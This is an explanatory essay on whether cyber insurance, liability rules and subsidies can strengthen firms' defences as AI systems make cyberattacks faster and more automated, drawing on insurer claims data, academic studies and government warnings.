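# Can Insurance, Liability and Subsidies Improve Defence Against AI-Enabled Cyberattacks?

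## What it would take for insurance, liability and subsidies to improve cyber defence

A cyberattack is a deliberate attempt to steal data, extort money or disrupt a service by breaking into computer systems or overloading them. Firms defend themselves with security controls such as a second login step, prompt software updates ("patching") or offline backups. Governments can order firms to adopt these controls, but many policymakers hope to rely largely on financial incentives. Insurers sell cover against cyber losses and can charge careless firms more. Courts can hold a firm liable, which means making it pay for harm that its carelessness caused. Governments can also subsidise protection through grants, tax relief or free services. Whether these incentives work matters more now that AI systems can find software flaws, write fraudulent messages and run intrusions with little human help.

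### Why firms spend too little on security

Many successful attacks exploit weaknesses that firms already know how to fix. Pain and Romanosky (2026), in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, a report for the insurance industry's Geneva Association, list phishing (messages that trick staff into giving access), weak passwords, unpatched software and misconfigured systems. Firms leave these weaknesses unfixed partly because of ignorance and tight budgets, and partly because of their incentives.

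A hypothetical payroll bureau with 30 staff pays wages for local businesses. Each year it runs a 1-in-100 risk of a serious break-in, which would cost the bureau USD 250,000 and cause another USD 250,000 in uncompensated losses to its clients and their employees. A monitoring service at USD 2,000 a year would halve the risk. This would cut the bureau's own expected loss by only USD 1,250 a year (half a percent of USD 250,000), so the bureau declines. The combined expected loss would fall by USD 2,500 a year (half a percent of USD 500,000), which is more than the service costs. Economists call the uncompensated loss an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the party making the decision.

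The externalities of a cyberattack can be large enough to affect a national economy. *Rebooting the UK's Cyber Strategy*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, puts the cost of the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover at an estimated £1.9 billion, with thousands of jobs at risk and a £1.5 billion government loan guarantee. The fall in car production after the attack cut UK output that September by 0.17%, according to official statistics in a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime*. When a carmaker sets its security budget, it has much less reason to count its suppliers' idle weeks than its own lost production.

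Buyers could correct some of this by paying more for safe products, but they mostly cannot tell which products are safe. A business choosing between two payroll programs can easily compare prices and features, but the quality of the code stays hidden until something goes wrong, and often afterwards too. A vendor that spends heavily on security has to charge more for a benefit it cannot easily prove, so it loses sales to a vendor that merely advertises security. The economist George Akerlof described this mechanism in the used-car market in 1970. When buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, they offer an average price, and the sellers of good cars withdraw.

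### How a cyber policy works

Insurers began to sell cyber insurance in the mid-to-late 1990s, at first to cover legal claims over online content and stolen data. A policy today usually has two parts, according to *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a study by staff of the Bank for International Settlements and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors. First-party cover pays the firm's own costs, such as investigation, lost income, data recovery and ransoms. Third-party cover pays for claims by others, including legal defence and, where the law allows, regulators' fines.

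Suppose the payroll bureau buys such a policy. It pays a premium of USD 3,400 a year. The limit, the most the insurer will pay, is USD 1 million. The retention (or deductible), the part of a loss that the bureau bears itself, is USD 10,000. For a covered loss above the retention, the insurer owes:

payout = the smaller of (loss − retention) and the limit

Now criminals lock the bureau's files with ransomware, malicious software that blocks access to data so that the attackers can demand payment. The bureau calls the insurer's emergency line and chooses a lawyer and a forensic investigator from the insurer's list of pre-approved firms. Their work costs USD 90,000. Rebuilding the systems costs USD 50,000, lost income comes to USD 60,000 and clients claim USD 50,000. The insurer pays USD 240,000 of the USD 250,000 total. If the loss had been USD 1.5 million, the insurer would have paid only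 USD 1 million and the bureau would have had to pay the remaining USD 500,000. The insurer also pays nothing for events that the contract excludes, such as acts of war.

For a firm with no security staff, the emergency help may matter as much as the money. Pain and Romanosky note that insurers negotiate fixed fees with response firms, often below market rates, and that about 52% of claims spending goes on lawyers, investigators and other crisis specialists. The police do not usually help a firm get its systems running again. In the portfolio behind Munich Re's *Cyber insurance* (2026), 62% of claims are for policyholders' own losses rather than claims by others. Pain and Romanosky cite payouts close to 70% of incident costs for small and medium-sized firms in the US, Canada and the UK, and a broker's finding that 92% of reported potential losses fell within cover. Both figures come from companies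 that make money from insurance, and neither can include firms that never bought a policy or never reported a loss.

The insurer buys reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. The reinsurer commonly takes a fixed share of the premiums and pays the same share of the claims. With a 60% share, it would receive USD 2,040 of the bureau's premium and pay USD 144,000 of the claim. Currat and colleagues report that insurers passed about 50% to 75% of all cyber premiums to reinsurers between 2022 and 2024, and that the five largest reinsurers accounted for 62% of premiums in 2025. Insurers buy so much reinsurance because one event can cause losses on many policies at once, a risk called accumulation. A flaw in widely used payroll software could bring claims from thousands of bureaus in the same week.

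### What insurance does to the incentive to take care

Before it bought the policy, the bureau stood to gain USD 1,250 a year from the monitoring service. If the insurer charges the same premium with or without monitoring, the bureau now gains only USD 50, half a percent of its USD 10,000 retention. This is moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will pay for the loss.

An insurer that can observe whether the bureau uses the monitoring service can restore the bureau's incentive to buy it. The service halves expected claims on the policy from USD 2,400 to USD 1,200 a year, so the insurer can offer a discount of USD 1,200. With the USD 50, the bureau's gain from the service returns to its uninsured level of USD 1,250, which is still less than the USD 2,000 price. Neither the bureau nor the insurer pays for the clients' uncompensated losses, so these do not affect the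 calculation. Accurate pricing therefore stops insurance from weakening defence, but does not by itself improve defence compared with having no insurance.

Insurers can do better than that only if they offer something the firm lacks. They see claims from many firms, so they may know which controls work, and they may supply those controls more cheaply. They can also refuse cover to a firm without them. Currat and colleagues describe insurers requiring multifactor login, tested backups and software that detects intruders on individual machines. Refusal has the most effect on firms that must have a policy. Pain and Romanosky observe that some companies buy cover only because a contract with a customer or supplier requires it. A bureau in that position would pay for monitoring even though the discount alone did not justify it.

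If the law let clients recover their full losses, monitoring would be worth USD 2,500 a year to the bureau, and it would buy the service. Once the bureau was insured, though, liability would influence it almost entirely through its premium, so liability also depends on insurers who can set premiums according to security. A subsidy of a little over USD 750 would also persuade the bureau to buy monitoring, but taxpayers would bear the cost and the government would have to choose a control worth subsidising.

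Pricing also matters because an insurer that charges careful and risky firms the same may lose the careful ones. Suppose another bureau has a 3-in-100 risk, so its expected claims are USD 7,200 a year. An insurer that cannot tell the two bureaus apart has to charge both the average, USD 4,800 before its own costs. The careful bureau then pays twice its expected claims and may drop its cover, which leaves the insurer with the riskier customer at too low a price. This is called adverse selection, where riskier firms buy more cover because insurers cannot distinguish them or do not price the difference.

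### Resilience and the resilience triangle

Policymakers want resilience, the ability of a firm or a society to prevent, absorb and recover from attacks, and fewer break-ins are only part of that. Pain and Romanosky illustrate resilience with a "resilience triangle" on a graph of a firm's output over time, where an attack pushes the line down and recovery brings it back up. The triangle's depth is the share of output lost at the worst moment, its duration is the time until output returns to normal, and its area is the total output lost. If recovery is steady, the area is half of depth times duration.

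The payroll bureau normally earns USD 10,000 a day. The attack stops 60% of its business, which then recovers steadily over 20 days, close to the 21-day average that Pain and Romanosky give for ransomware. Because the daily loss falls steadily from USD 6,000 to zero, the total is half of USD 6,000 times 20, or the USD 60,000 of lost income in the bureau's claim. Good backups that cut recovery to ten days would halve that loss. So would separating the bureau's networks, if that kept the initial stoppage to 30%. Preventing the attack would avoid the loss entirely.

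Actual incidents vary widely in depth and duration. An outage at Amazon's cloud service in October 2025 was deep but lasted around 15 hours, while the attack on the retailer Marks & Spencer in April 2025 disrupted many online services for six weeks and some for 15 weeks. The same event can also affect firms very differently. When the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update in July 2024, it reported that 99% of its customers were running again by the end of the day, yet Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights and lost over USD 500 million. A firm's preparation can matter as much as the incident itself. The triangle is a poorer guide to fraud and data theft, which may barely reduce output while occupying managers for months and driving customers away. It also leaves out harm to anyone but the firm itself.

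### How much insurers cover today

Cyber insurance is still a small business. Pain and Romanosky put global premiums at about USD 16 billion in 2025, up from under USD 1.5 billion in 2013, which is roughly 1% of all property and casualty insurance. Large reinsurers give similar estimates. Swiss Re projected USD 15.6 billion for 2025, according to Araullo (2025), *Cyber insurance premiums surpass US$15bn, but rate deterioration to continue*, and Munich Re's *Global Cyber Risk and Insurance Survey 2026* (2026) gives nearly USD 15 billion. Munich Re expects about USD 28 billion by 2030, which would take growth of some 13% a year, whereas Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* puts growth since 2022 at 5% a year. Both firms sell cyber reinsurance and would gain from faster growth.

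Larger firms are much more likely to have cyber insurance. Swiss Re estimates that 5–10% of the very smallest firms have cover, against 10–20% of small and medium-sized firms, 40–50% of mid-sized companies and 60–70% of large ones. Pain and Romanosky put the worldwide figure for small and medium-sized firms at around 10%, so insurers' efforts to improve their customers' security leave out about nine in ten of these firms. In a 2024 Munich Re survey that Currat and colleagues cite, a third of respondents gave price as a reason for not having cyber insurance, and about a quarter did not know it existed.

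The gap looks even wider when measured by losses. Currat and colleagues repeat an industry estimate that insurers cover only about 1% of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents. A Munich Re executive quoted in Asia Insurance Post put the share under 5%, and possibly as low as 1%. By Munich Re's count, insurers covered 48% of losses from natural disasters in 2025.

The 1% figure is uncertain because nobody knows the total cost of cybercrime. Currat and colleagues found annual estimates from around USD 1 trillion to more than USD 10 trillion. Premiums of USD 16 billion equal 1.6% of the low figure and 0.16% of the high one, and in an ordinary year insurers pay out less than they collect. An insured share of 1% therefore fits only the bottom of the range. Projections also disagree. Munich Re uses USD 14 trillion for 2028, while the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures expects USD 12.2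 trillion in 2031.

National figures are hardly more reliable. The consultancy KPMG modelled costs for the British government in *Economic modelling of sector specific costings of cyber attacks*. The science and technology ministry, DSIT, published the work, and its *Independent research on the economic impact of cyber attacks on the UK* gives the result as almost £195,000 per significant attack and £14.7 billion a year for British business. *The true cost of cyber attacks*, by the security software company ESET, puts the annual cost at £64 billion, more than four times as much. The World Bank's *A Review of the Economic Costs of Cyber Incidents* (2024) found a wide variety of unfounded estimates and stressed how hard it is to measure indirect costs, such as harm to reputation or to a supplier's sales.

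Estimates of the cost of a single incident depend heavily on whose incidents are sampled. Currat and colleagues cite an average of USD 269,000 for a ransomware claim at one insurer, and USD 4.44 million for a data breach in an IBM study. Insurance covers a small share of losses whichever total is used, but none of the totals is good enough to show how much a given policy would save.

### The argument in six premises

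The hope that insurance, liability and subsidies will improve cyber defence amounts to an argument with six premises.

1. Insurers can see how secure a firm is, and they price what they see. This is a claim about underwriting, the insurer's decision whether to cover a firm, on what terms and at what price. If it is false, the payroll bureau gets no discount for its monitoring service, and careful firms pay for careless ones.

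2. Insured firms respond by improving their security. A discount or a condition of cover has to outweigh the cost and nuisance of the change, and the improvement has to last after the insurer has issued the policy.

3. The controls that firms adopt reduce losses, also against AI-enabled attacks, meaning attacks in which an AI system does part or all of the work. Insurers learned which controls to ask for from years of attacks that people ran by hand.

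4. Losses stay insurable as attacks scale, that is, as they grow in number, speed or reach without a matching growth in human attackers. Insurers can raise premiums to match more frequent losses, so long as firms will pay. Losses that strike most customers together are another matter, because they can exceed the capital that insurers and reinsurers hold.

5. Liability puts the remaining losses on those who can prevent them. Sometimes that is the hacked firm, and sometimes it is the maker of the software through which the attackers came in.

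6. Subsidies or public cover reach what markets miss, including the small firms that buy no insurance and the catastrophes that no insurer will take on.

The argument can still hold if some of these premises are false. Insurers who cannot price security finely can still require a short list of controls, and a government can require or subsidise the same controls for uninsured firms. But the argument depends on the controls working. If multifactor login and patching do little against automated attackers, then discounts, court judgments and grants all push firms to buy the wrong protection, and better pricing would increase that pressure.

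## How AI changes the number, speed and cost of cyberattacks

AI can increase losses from cyberattacks without creating a new kind of attack, by increasing the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds or the damage from a success. The time between an attacker's entry and the damage also matters to defenders, because they can only limit an attack during that time.

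### How small gains multiply

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of AI-assisted attacks, each for one type of attacker and target. All nine calculate the expected yearly loss in the same way:

expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

One model covers ransomware attacks on firms with 75 to 250 employees. Gangs of about ten people enter through an unpatched flaw in a system connected to the internet, steal the firm's data and then encrypt it. Murray and colleagues estimated from police and industry data that, without useful AI, 10 such gangs would each make 200 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 6.4% chance of getting through all nine steps that can fail, such as running malicious code on the first machine or spreading to others. A successful attack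 costs the victim about USD 0.8 million, mostly for recovery, so losses would total about USD 102 million a year.

To estimate what AI adds, the researchers linked each factor to the scores of AI systems on two sets of hacking tasks. Nine human experts supplied estimates for the ransomware model, and a language model playing five security specialists supplied a second set. Multiplying out the language model's most likely value for each factor gives these results:

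| | Little or no AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Harm per success | USD 0.80m | USD 0.91m | USD 0.95m |
| Expected yearly loss | USD 102m | USD 258m | USD 599m |

With the AI of 2025, the expected loss is two and a half times the baseline, although no single factor doubles. The chance of success contributes most in this model because it is the product of the chances of completing nine steps, so an average gain of about 6% per step raises it from 6.4% to 11%. In the other models, different factors matter most, but never the number of attempts per attacker. The simulated experts expected that attackers who try more often would run short of infrastructure and attract police attention.

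If the payroll bureau's risk grew in the same proportion as in the middle column, its chance of a serious break-in would rise from 1 in 100 to about 2.2 in 100, and the cost of a break-in to the bureau would rise from USD 250,000 to about USD 284,000. If the monitoring service still halved the risk, it would save the bureau about USD 3,150 a year, so the bureau would pay the USD 2,000 without a discount or subsidy. An insurer that kept charging USD 3,400 would expect to pay about USD 6,100 a year in claims.

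The table illustrates how the factors combine but is a poor forecast. When Murray and colleagues drew each factor from its full range of estimates, the yearly loss with 2025 AI ranged from USD 9 million to USD 1.7 billion. The human experts expected much larger increases than the language model did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The risk models also assume attackers have unrestricted access to AI, and they leave out defenders' responses. In two of the nine models, espionage by elite state hackers and ransomware against large firms, the estimated risk fell with 2025 AI. The simulated experts thought unreliable tools would hinder skilled attackers, and they gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages.

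### More attackers and more attempts

The figure insurers and regulators quote most often comes from the security company CrowdStrike, which reported that AI-enabled attacks rose by 89% in 2025, according to Currat and colleagues. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) describes the same figure as a rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries". On that definition, an established gang that starts using AI would add its attacks to the count even if it attacked no more often than before. Currat and colleagues also cite the insurer Beazley's security arm, which saw active exploitation rise by 43% in the first quarter of 2026 compared with the previous quarter. That figure covers only one quarter and includes attacks with and without AI.

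The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, gave stronger evidence that AI now runs whole intrusions. ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's term for AI under an executive order.) The FBI described attackers using agent frameworks, which are programs that let an AI model plan and carry out a series of actions, for several phases of an intrusion, from reconnaissance to data theft. Since at least October, the attackers had targeted organisations around the world in several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. The FBI listed the typical signs of these attacks as very fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and immediate use of newly found passwords.

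The notice gives no count of incidents and names no victims. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal, state and local bodies and infrastructure operators. *US Officials Link Recent CIA and FBI Hacks to Chinese Operatives* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that US officials believe hackers affiliated with China were most likely behind recent AI-assisted break-ins at the CIA and the FBI. State hackers were already capable before they had AI, so such cases are weak evidence of whether AI enables new attackers.

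ARTEX, the one framework that the FBI names, is an open-source tool for testing a network's defences by attacking it. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), which summarises a report in The Hacker News, abuse began within weeks of the tool's release in July. The code-sharing site GitHub removed ARTEX on 8 October, but a search of web data from June to late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and security testers, so the number of criminals among the users is unknown.

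People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, but they spend less time on each one. In the ransomware model, time limits how many attacks a gang can attempt. Murray and colleagues estimated that an average attempt takes one person four to five days, which would limit a ten-person gang to about 150 attempts a year. An AI agent that does most of the hands-on work would raise that limit, perhaps by more than the simulated experts allowed for in 2025.

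### Software flaws and the time to react

AI can also help attackers find more software flaws to exploit. Currat and colleagues report that leading models find flaws on their own, faster and in larger numbers than human teams. Defenders can use the same models to find unknown flaws sooner, at lower cost and without specialist skills. Flaws were already plentiful. According to the security firm SentinelOne, cited by Murray and colleagues, the US National Vulnerability Database had recorded over 30,000 new flaws and classed half of them as high or critical in severity. Such a count is an imperfect measure of danger, since many flaws are recorded because a researcher found them and told the maker.

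Attackers also exploit flaws sooner. An earlier measurement by Google's security arm Mandiant put the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation at 63 days (cited in Hoffman and Uddagiri, *After Mythos*). The average is now minus seven days, according to the insurer Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report*. A negative average means attackers used many flaws before a patch existed, so even a firm that installs every update on the day of release is exposed to those flaws.

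Attackers now spread faster once inside a network. CrowdStrike found that the average time between entry and the first move to another machine fell from 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 minutes in 2025, and its fastest case took 27 seconds. The average covers attackers in general, and they were speeding up before they had much help from AI. Murray and colleagues cite the security firm Secureworks, which found that the average time ransomware gangs spent inside a network before attacking fell from 4.5 days in 2022 to under 24 hours in 2023. Secureworks attributed this to the gangs' wish to avoid detection.

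Resilience describes a ransomware operation, JADEPUFFER, that better illustrates what AI adds. The security firm Sysdig analysed the operation, which ran from reconnaissance to data destruction with no human operator and corrected a failed step in 31 seconds. A security team that has to read an alert and telephone someone cannot respond that quickly. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI now advises firms to contain AI attacks automatically and to require human approval for payments.

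### What insurers have paid for

Insurers' losses have mostly not risen steeply so far, which suggests that AI has not yet multiplied successful attacks. Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) found that the average claim at the insurer, which has more than 100,000 policyholders, cost 19% less in 2025 than a year earlier, although attacks increased. Two old forms of fraud made up 58% of claims: business email compromise, in which a criminal takes over or imitates a work email account, and funds transfer fraud, in which a criminal gets the firm's money sent to the wrong account.

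Business email compromise became 15% more frequent in 2025, while the average loss fell by 28% to USD 27,000, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture*. Together, these changes cut the expected loss per policyholder by about 17%. Coalition also recovered USD 21.8 million in stolen funds. However, criminals' methods are changing. In 20% of transfer frauds, they sent false instructions straight to a bank without needing to fool any employee, according to Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report*.

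The insurer Resilience, whose customers average about USD 2 billion in revenue, attributes 85.3% of its losses in the first half of 2026 to social engineering (tricking a person into giving access or money), up from 17.7% two years earlier. It had already linked the rise of phishing in its 2025 claims to AI, according to Claims Journal's *Cyber Claims Data Shows 'New Economics' of Cybercrime* (2026).

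However, the share rose largely because other losses shrank. Incidents at suppliers accounted for 81.5% of Resilience's losses in early 2024 but only 2.3% in early 2026. Total losses, calculated by multiplying the frequency of claims, the proportion that led to a loss and the average loss, fell from about USD 2.6 million per 100 policies in the first half of 2024 to USD 0.7 million in the first half of 2026. Losses from social engineering rose from about USD 0.5 million to USD 1 million in late 2024, then fell to USD 0.6 million. Some recent claims may still turn into losses, but these figures do not show AI making social engineering steadily more expensive for the insurer.

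Cyber claims at Chubb, a large American insurer, have become more frequent in the United States since 2022 among both small and large customers, according to its *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026). The average cost of a claim stayed stable for small firms but rose sharply for the largest. Chubb attributes the higher costs to business interruption and to lawsuits over data breaches and privacy, neither of which requires AI. In its example of payment fraud, which also would not have required AI, a new employee changed a supplier's bank details after a false message, without telephoning the supplier, and the company lost more than USD 100,000.

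All three insurers benefit if their customers appear well protected, and their data leave out uninsured firms. Even so, a large wave of successful AI-enabled attacks on insured firms would very likely have shown up in their claims to mid-2026. Those claims predate the campaigns that the FBI says began in October.

### Why claims files rarely record AI

Resilience reported no losses in the first half of 2026 from "AI-specific attack vectors", such as the misuse of AI agents or attacks on a company's own AI models. This category leaves out much of criminals' use of AI. The same report describes a finance chief who joined an audio-only meeting where AI-generated voices of the chief executive and a well-known lawyer discussed an urgent acquisition, and the fake chief executive told the finance chief to wire the money. The case cost little because Resilience helped to recover all the money, but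 any loss would have counted as social engineering, not as an AI-specific attack.

The German insurer Allianz examined this problem in a November 2026 report. According to Hinton's summary, most insurers have no system for tracking AI's part in a claim, so losses end up under cyber, product liability or directors' liability insurance. Companies also often fail to document their own use of AI, and a single loss can fit several categories. Allianz proposes four types of AI loss: harm done directly by an AI system, losses from the way a firm governs or advertises AI, attacks and fraud that AI makes larger or faster, and outages that cost more because a firm relies on AI.

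Evidence that AI was used in these attacks is often missing. Allianz's *AI Risk* says that AI's involvement in a cyberattack may be highly likely but impossible to prove. Investigators can recover a fraudulent email from a server, but the email does not show whether a person or a language model wrote it. Some ARTEX attacks leave the word "artex" in a network's logs, though the FBI warns that attackers may change such labels. Insurers also have little reason to pay for a longer investigation if the policy covers the loss whether or not AI was used.

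Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's work on AI claims, calls confirmed AI losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". Allianz has an interest in that view because it sells cover for these risks, but its account of the missing records is convincing. Hinton also reports an FBI estimate that AI-related cybercrime cost Americans USD 893 million in 2025. Victims also struggle to recognise AI, so this estimate is no more complete than the insurers' files. The lack of recorded AI losses in claims data is therefore weak evidence that AI plays no part. Total claimed losses are more informative because they include losses whatever their cause.

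### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It restricted the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in critical software. Weiss's article for actuaries, *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw?*, found opinion divided on whether Mythos was a real step change. *After Mythos*, by the insurer Coalition, called it a turning point but concluded that it would not make cyber risk uninsurable, a conclusion Coalition's business depends on.

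Jim Williamson, chief executive of the insurer and reinsurer Everest, thinks defenders are better placed than attackers (Sclafane, 2026, *Mythos Myths*, in the trade magazine Carrier Management). He said the alarming demonstrations involved businesses that had no defences and did nothing to respond, whereas Everest and its clients use good tools at scale, including AI. He also argued that criminals can only borrow a capability like that of Mythos, not build one. He expected phishing to become a little easier and thought it very unlikely that an AI attack would bring down a major cloud service.

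Resilience's data partly support his view. None of its claims in the first half of 2026 involved a fully automated attack or a flaw that a leading AI model had discovered, and known vulnerabilities caused 7% of losses, down from 25% in late 2024. His point about building such models is weaker, because the attackers in the FBI's notice did not need to train their own model, and anyone could download ARTEX.

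Evan Greenberg, Chubb's chief executive, made the main counterargument in April, before Williamson spoke. He told analysts that AI can combine minor weaknesses into a serious one and may find flaws before the software's supplier does. "It doesn't mean the patch has been created," he said (Insurance Journal, 2026). The supplier still has to write a fix and every customer has to install it, and criminals can study the fix to learn where the flaw was. Murray and colleagues cite British government agencies, which found that a working attack usually circulates on criminal forums within a week of a patch, while 10% of devices may remain unpatched after four months. The software-flaw losses that Resilience has paid for in 2026 came from this kind of delay, including a missed patch on a device exposed to the internet.

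AI may therefore help well-defended firms while hurting others. Williamson was describing a reinsurer and its clients. But the payroll bureau has to wait for its software maker to write the fix, and then for one of its 30 staff to find time to install it. Most firms of its kind have no cyber insurer to press them.

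## Whether insurers can see and price a firm's security

The payroll bureau's discount for its monitoring service depended on an insurer being able to observe the service and lower the premium for it. Insurers do observe part of a firm's security, but the best evidence suggests that little of what they observe affects the price. They rely more on rejecting some applicants, largely based on the applicants' own answers, and on limiting how much they promise to pay.

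### From the application form to the policy

The bureau first fills in a form giving its size, its sector, the personal data it holds and its security measures. Such forms usually cover network protection, access controls such as multifactor login, backups, staff awareness and privacy rules, according to the Stimson Center's *Market Incentives*. Underwriters used to visit clients with security specialists, then moved to long questionnaires and later to streamlined ones. According to Pain and Romanosky, the broker Howden now quotes online for firms with revenue of up to USD 250 million, based on their name, industry, revenue and website. Software remotely gathers further data on the firm's security.

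A form can reveal things an outsider cannot observe, such as whether the bureau keeps an offline copy of its payroll records and has ever tried to restore it. But the answers come from somebody who wants the policy and may not understand the question. The office manager could tick the box for multifactor login because staff use it for email, even though the contractor who maintains the server logs in with only a password. Pain and Romanosky cite earlier research finding that questionnaires often understated technical features that matter to the risk.

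The insurer may then scan the bureau's systems from the internet. A scan picks up open ports (where a computer accepts connections), known software flaws and signs of malware. Criminals often use the same openings. By Coalition's count, 45% of ransomware claims in 2024 began with unauthorised access to a virtual private network, the encrypted connection staff use to reach a firm's systems from elsewhere, and 18% began with software for controlling a computer remotely. A scan can find both kinds of system, but it cannot detect whether an employee has given away the password, or assess the bureau's backups, internal monitoring or plans for working through an outage. It is of little use against payment fraud, where the best defence may be a clerk who telephones the supplier before changing bank details.

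An insurer can learn far more about a firm's internal security by requiring a penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in. But the results describe the systems only as they were on the day of the test, while the policy usually runs for a year and criminals now exploit many flaws before a patch exists.

Specialist companies score a firm's security from what they can observe from outside, much as credit agencies rate borrowers. These scores have some power to predict incidents, but Pain and Romanosky's report gives two reasons why an underwriter might hesitate to use them. Usually only large insurers have access to them, and the scoring companies sometimes adjust scores after an incident. If a company lowers a firm's score after a hack, the historical record makes the score look more predictive than it was before the hack, when an underwriter would have needed it.

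With this information the underwriter can refuse the bureau, accept it on conditions, charge it more or offer it a lower limit. Allianz has turned down a financial company with inadequate protection of its network and devices, and an airport that had weak backups, little control over its suppliers and no multifactor login for remote access.

### What one broker's contracts show

In *Selection and Screening in Cyber Insurance Markets* (2025), Dingchen Ning, an economist at the University of St. Gallen, examined which of these steps affect the outcome. Ning used data from one of the largest insurance brokers on US contracts sold between 2019 and 2022. The data combine each firm's purchases of cyber cover, past incidents and risk indicators, including security scores from outside vendors.

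Firms at higher risk were more likely to engage the broker and more likely to buy cover. This could be because firms that know they are exposed seek cover, or because insurers deliberately choose risky firms and charge them accordingly. The second explanation would support the idea that insurers price the risk they see.

To separate the two, Ning used the broker's surveys, in which firms assessed their own security. The surveys distinguished firms that intended to apply from firms that ended up with a policy. Ning explains in a summary for Pain and Romanosky's report that firms tended to apply after an incident or a fall in their security score. Once firms had applied, their survey answers had a statistically significant link with obtaining cover, but their score and size did not. Insurers were therefore screening, but with answers that Ning found to be only weakly correlated with the underlying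 risk.

Prices responded even less. Security scores had no meaningful effect on small firms' premiums, and small firms with recent incidents received higher coverage limits. Insurers contained their exposure mainly by capping cover, especially for large firms.

It is adverse selection when riskier firms buy more cover at prices that barely reflect their risk, and Ning found support for it in market-wide data too. He used a difference-in-differences method, comparing the change over time in a group affected by a tax reform with the change in an unaffected group. A tax reform is useful here because it can alter insurers' costs without altering how well their customers defend themselves. Oyima-Antseleve (2023) studied publicly traded companies using a different set of security scores and also raised concerns about adverse selection, because some firms bought insurance in place of better defences.

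The study's findings on prices and coverage limits come from a single broker's contracts, and its clients may differ from those of other brokers. The weak link between scores and premiums could mean either that insurers ignored useful scores or that many insurers did not have them. The payroll bureau gets no discount either way, so the difference hardly matters to it. The riskier customers could also have become riskier after buying cover, but Ning found no evidence of this.

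I would be wrong to read the result as wholly discouraging, however.

Firms that seek cyber insurance often have the most security weaknesses to fix, so an insurer with an effective way to press its customers to improve would reach the firms that most need to.

### Why insurers limit cover instead of varying the price

A coverage limit fixes the most that an insurer can lose on one customer, however badly it has misjudged that customer's risk. Eling, Kartasheva and Ning (2024), in *The supply of cyber risk insurance*, attribute insurers' preference for limits to constraints on capital. Outside capital is expensive because rare cyber losses can be vastly larger than typical ones, nobody knows their distribution well, and outside investors know less than the insurer about the risks they would be backing. Using a 2017 change in the tax treatment of reinsurance bought from foreign affiliates,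 they found that insurers rely mainly on capital from within their own groups. An insurer with little capital to spare has to restrict the total it could lose, and lower limits do that directly. The US Government Accountability Office (2021) found that insurers reduced limits as attacks increased.

Caps on cover do preserve some incentive to take care. Suppose a manufacturer has a 1-in-100 chance each year of losing USD 20 million and can buy only USD 5 million of cover. It would bear the other USD 15 million itself, so halving the risk is worth about USD 75,000 a year to it, whatever the insurer knows about its security. But the cap gives the same incentive to a manufacturer with excellent defences as to one with none, and it gives no incentive to a small firm whose likely losses fall within its limit.

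### Why refusal can work where a discount fails

If a firm pays USD 20,000 a year for cover and its insurer would like it to adopt a control costing USD 15,000 a year, a 25% discount would save the firm USD 5,000. The firm would still be USD 10,000 worse off, less whatever it saved in uninsured losses. The insurer could not close that gap with a larger discount, because it would save too little in claims. If it expects to pay out 70% of the premium in claims, or USD 14,000, a control that halved claims would fund a discount of USD 7,000. Even a control that prevented every claim would fund only USD 14,000, which is less than the control costs.

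Now suppose the firm has a contract worth USD 60,000 a year in profit, before paying for insurance and the control, with a customer who requires its suppliers to carry cyber insurance. If no insurer will accept the firm without the control, the firm adopts it, because spending USD 35,000 on the premium and the control leaves USD 25,000, while spending nothing loses the contract.

A condition is also easier for the insurer to apply than a discount. To set a fair discount, the insurer has to estimate how far the control reduces this firm's expected claims, whereas to enforce a condition it only has to establish whether the firm has the control. The drawback is that the firm's decision now depends on the value of the contract, so it will adopt even a poor control. The insurer gains from anything that cuts claims at the customer's expense, but the condition is worthwhile overall only if the control's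 combined savings for the insurer, the firm and the people a break-in would harm exceed USD 15,000 a year.

### What competition does to screening

The condition stops working if a rival insurer offers the same cover without it. If the rival charges USD 20,000, the firm saves USD 15,000 by switching. To win the firm back, the strict insurer would have to charge less than USD 5,000, but it would expect to pay USD 7,000 in claims even with the control in place. The rival's premium still covers its expected claims of USD 14,000.

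Insurers can impose strict conditions most easily when cover is scarce, as it was while premiums were rising in 2021 and 2022. Premium rates have since fallen, and an underwriter who insists on an unpopular control in a falling market loses the customer to another insurer.

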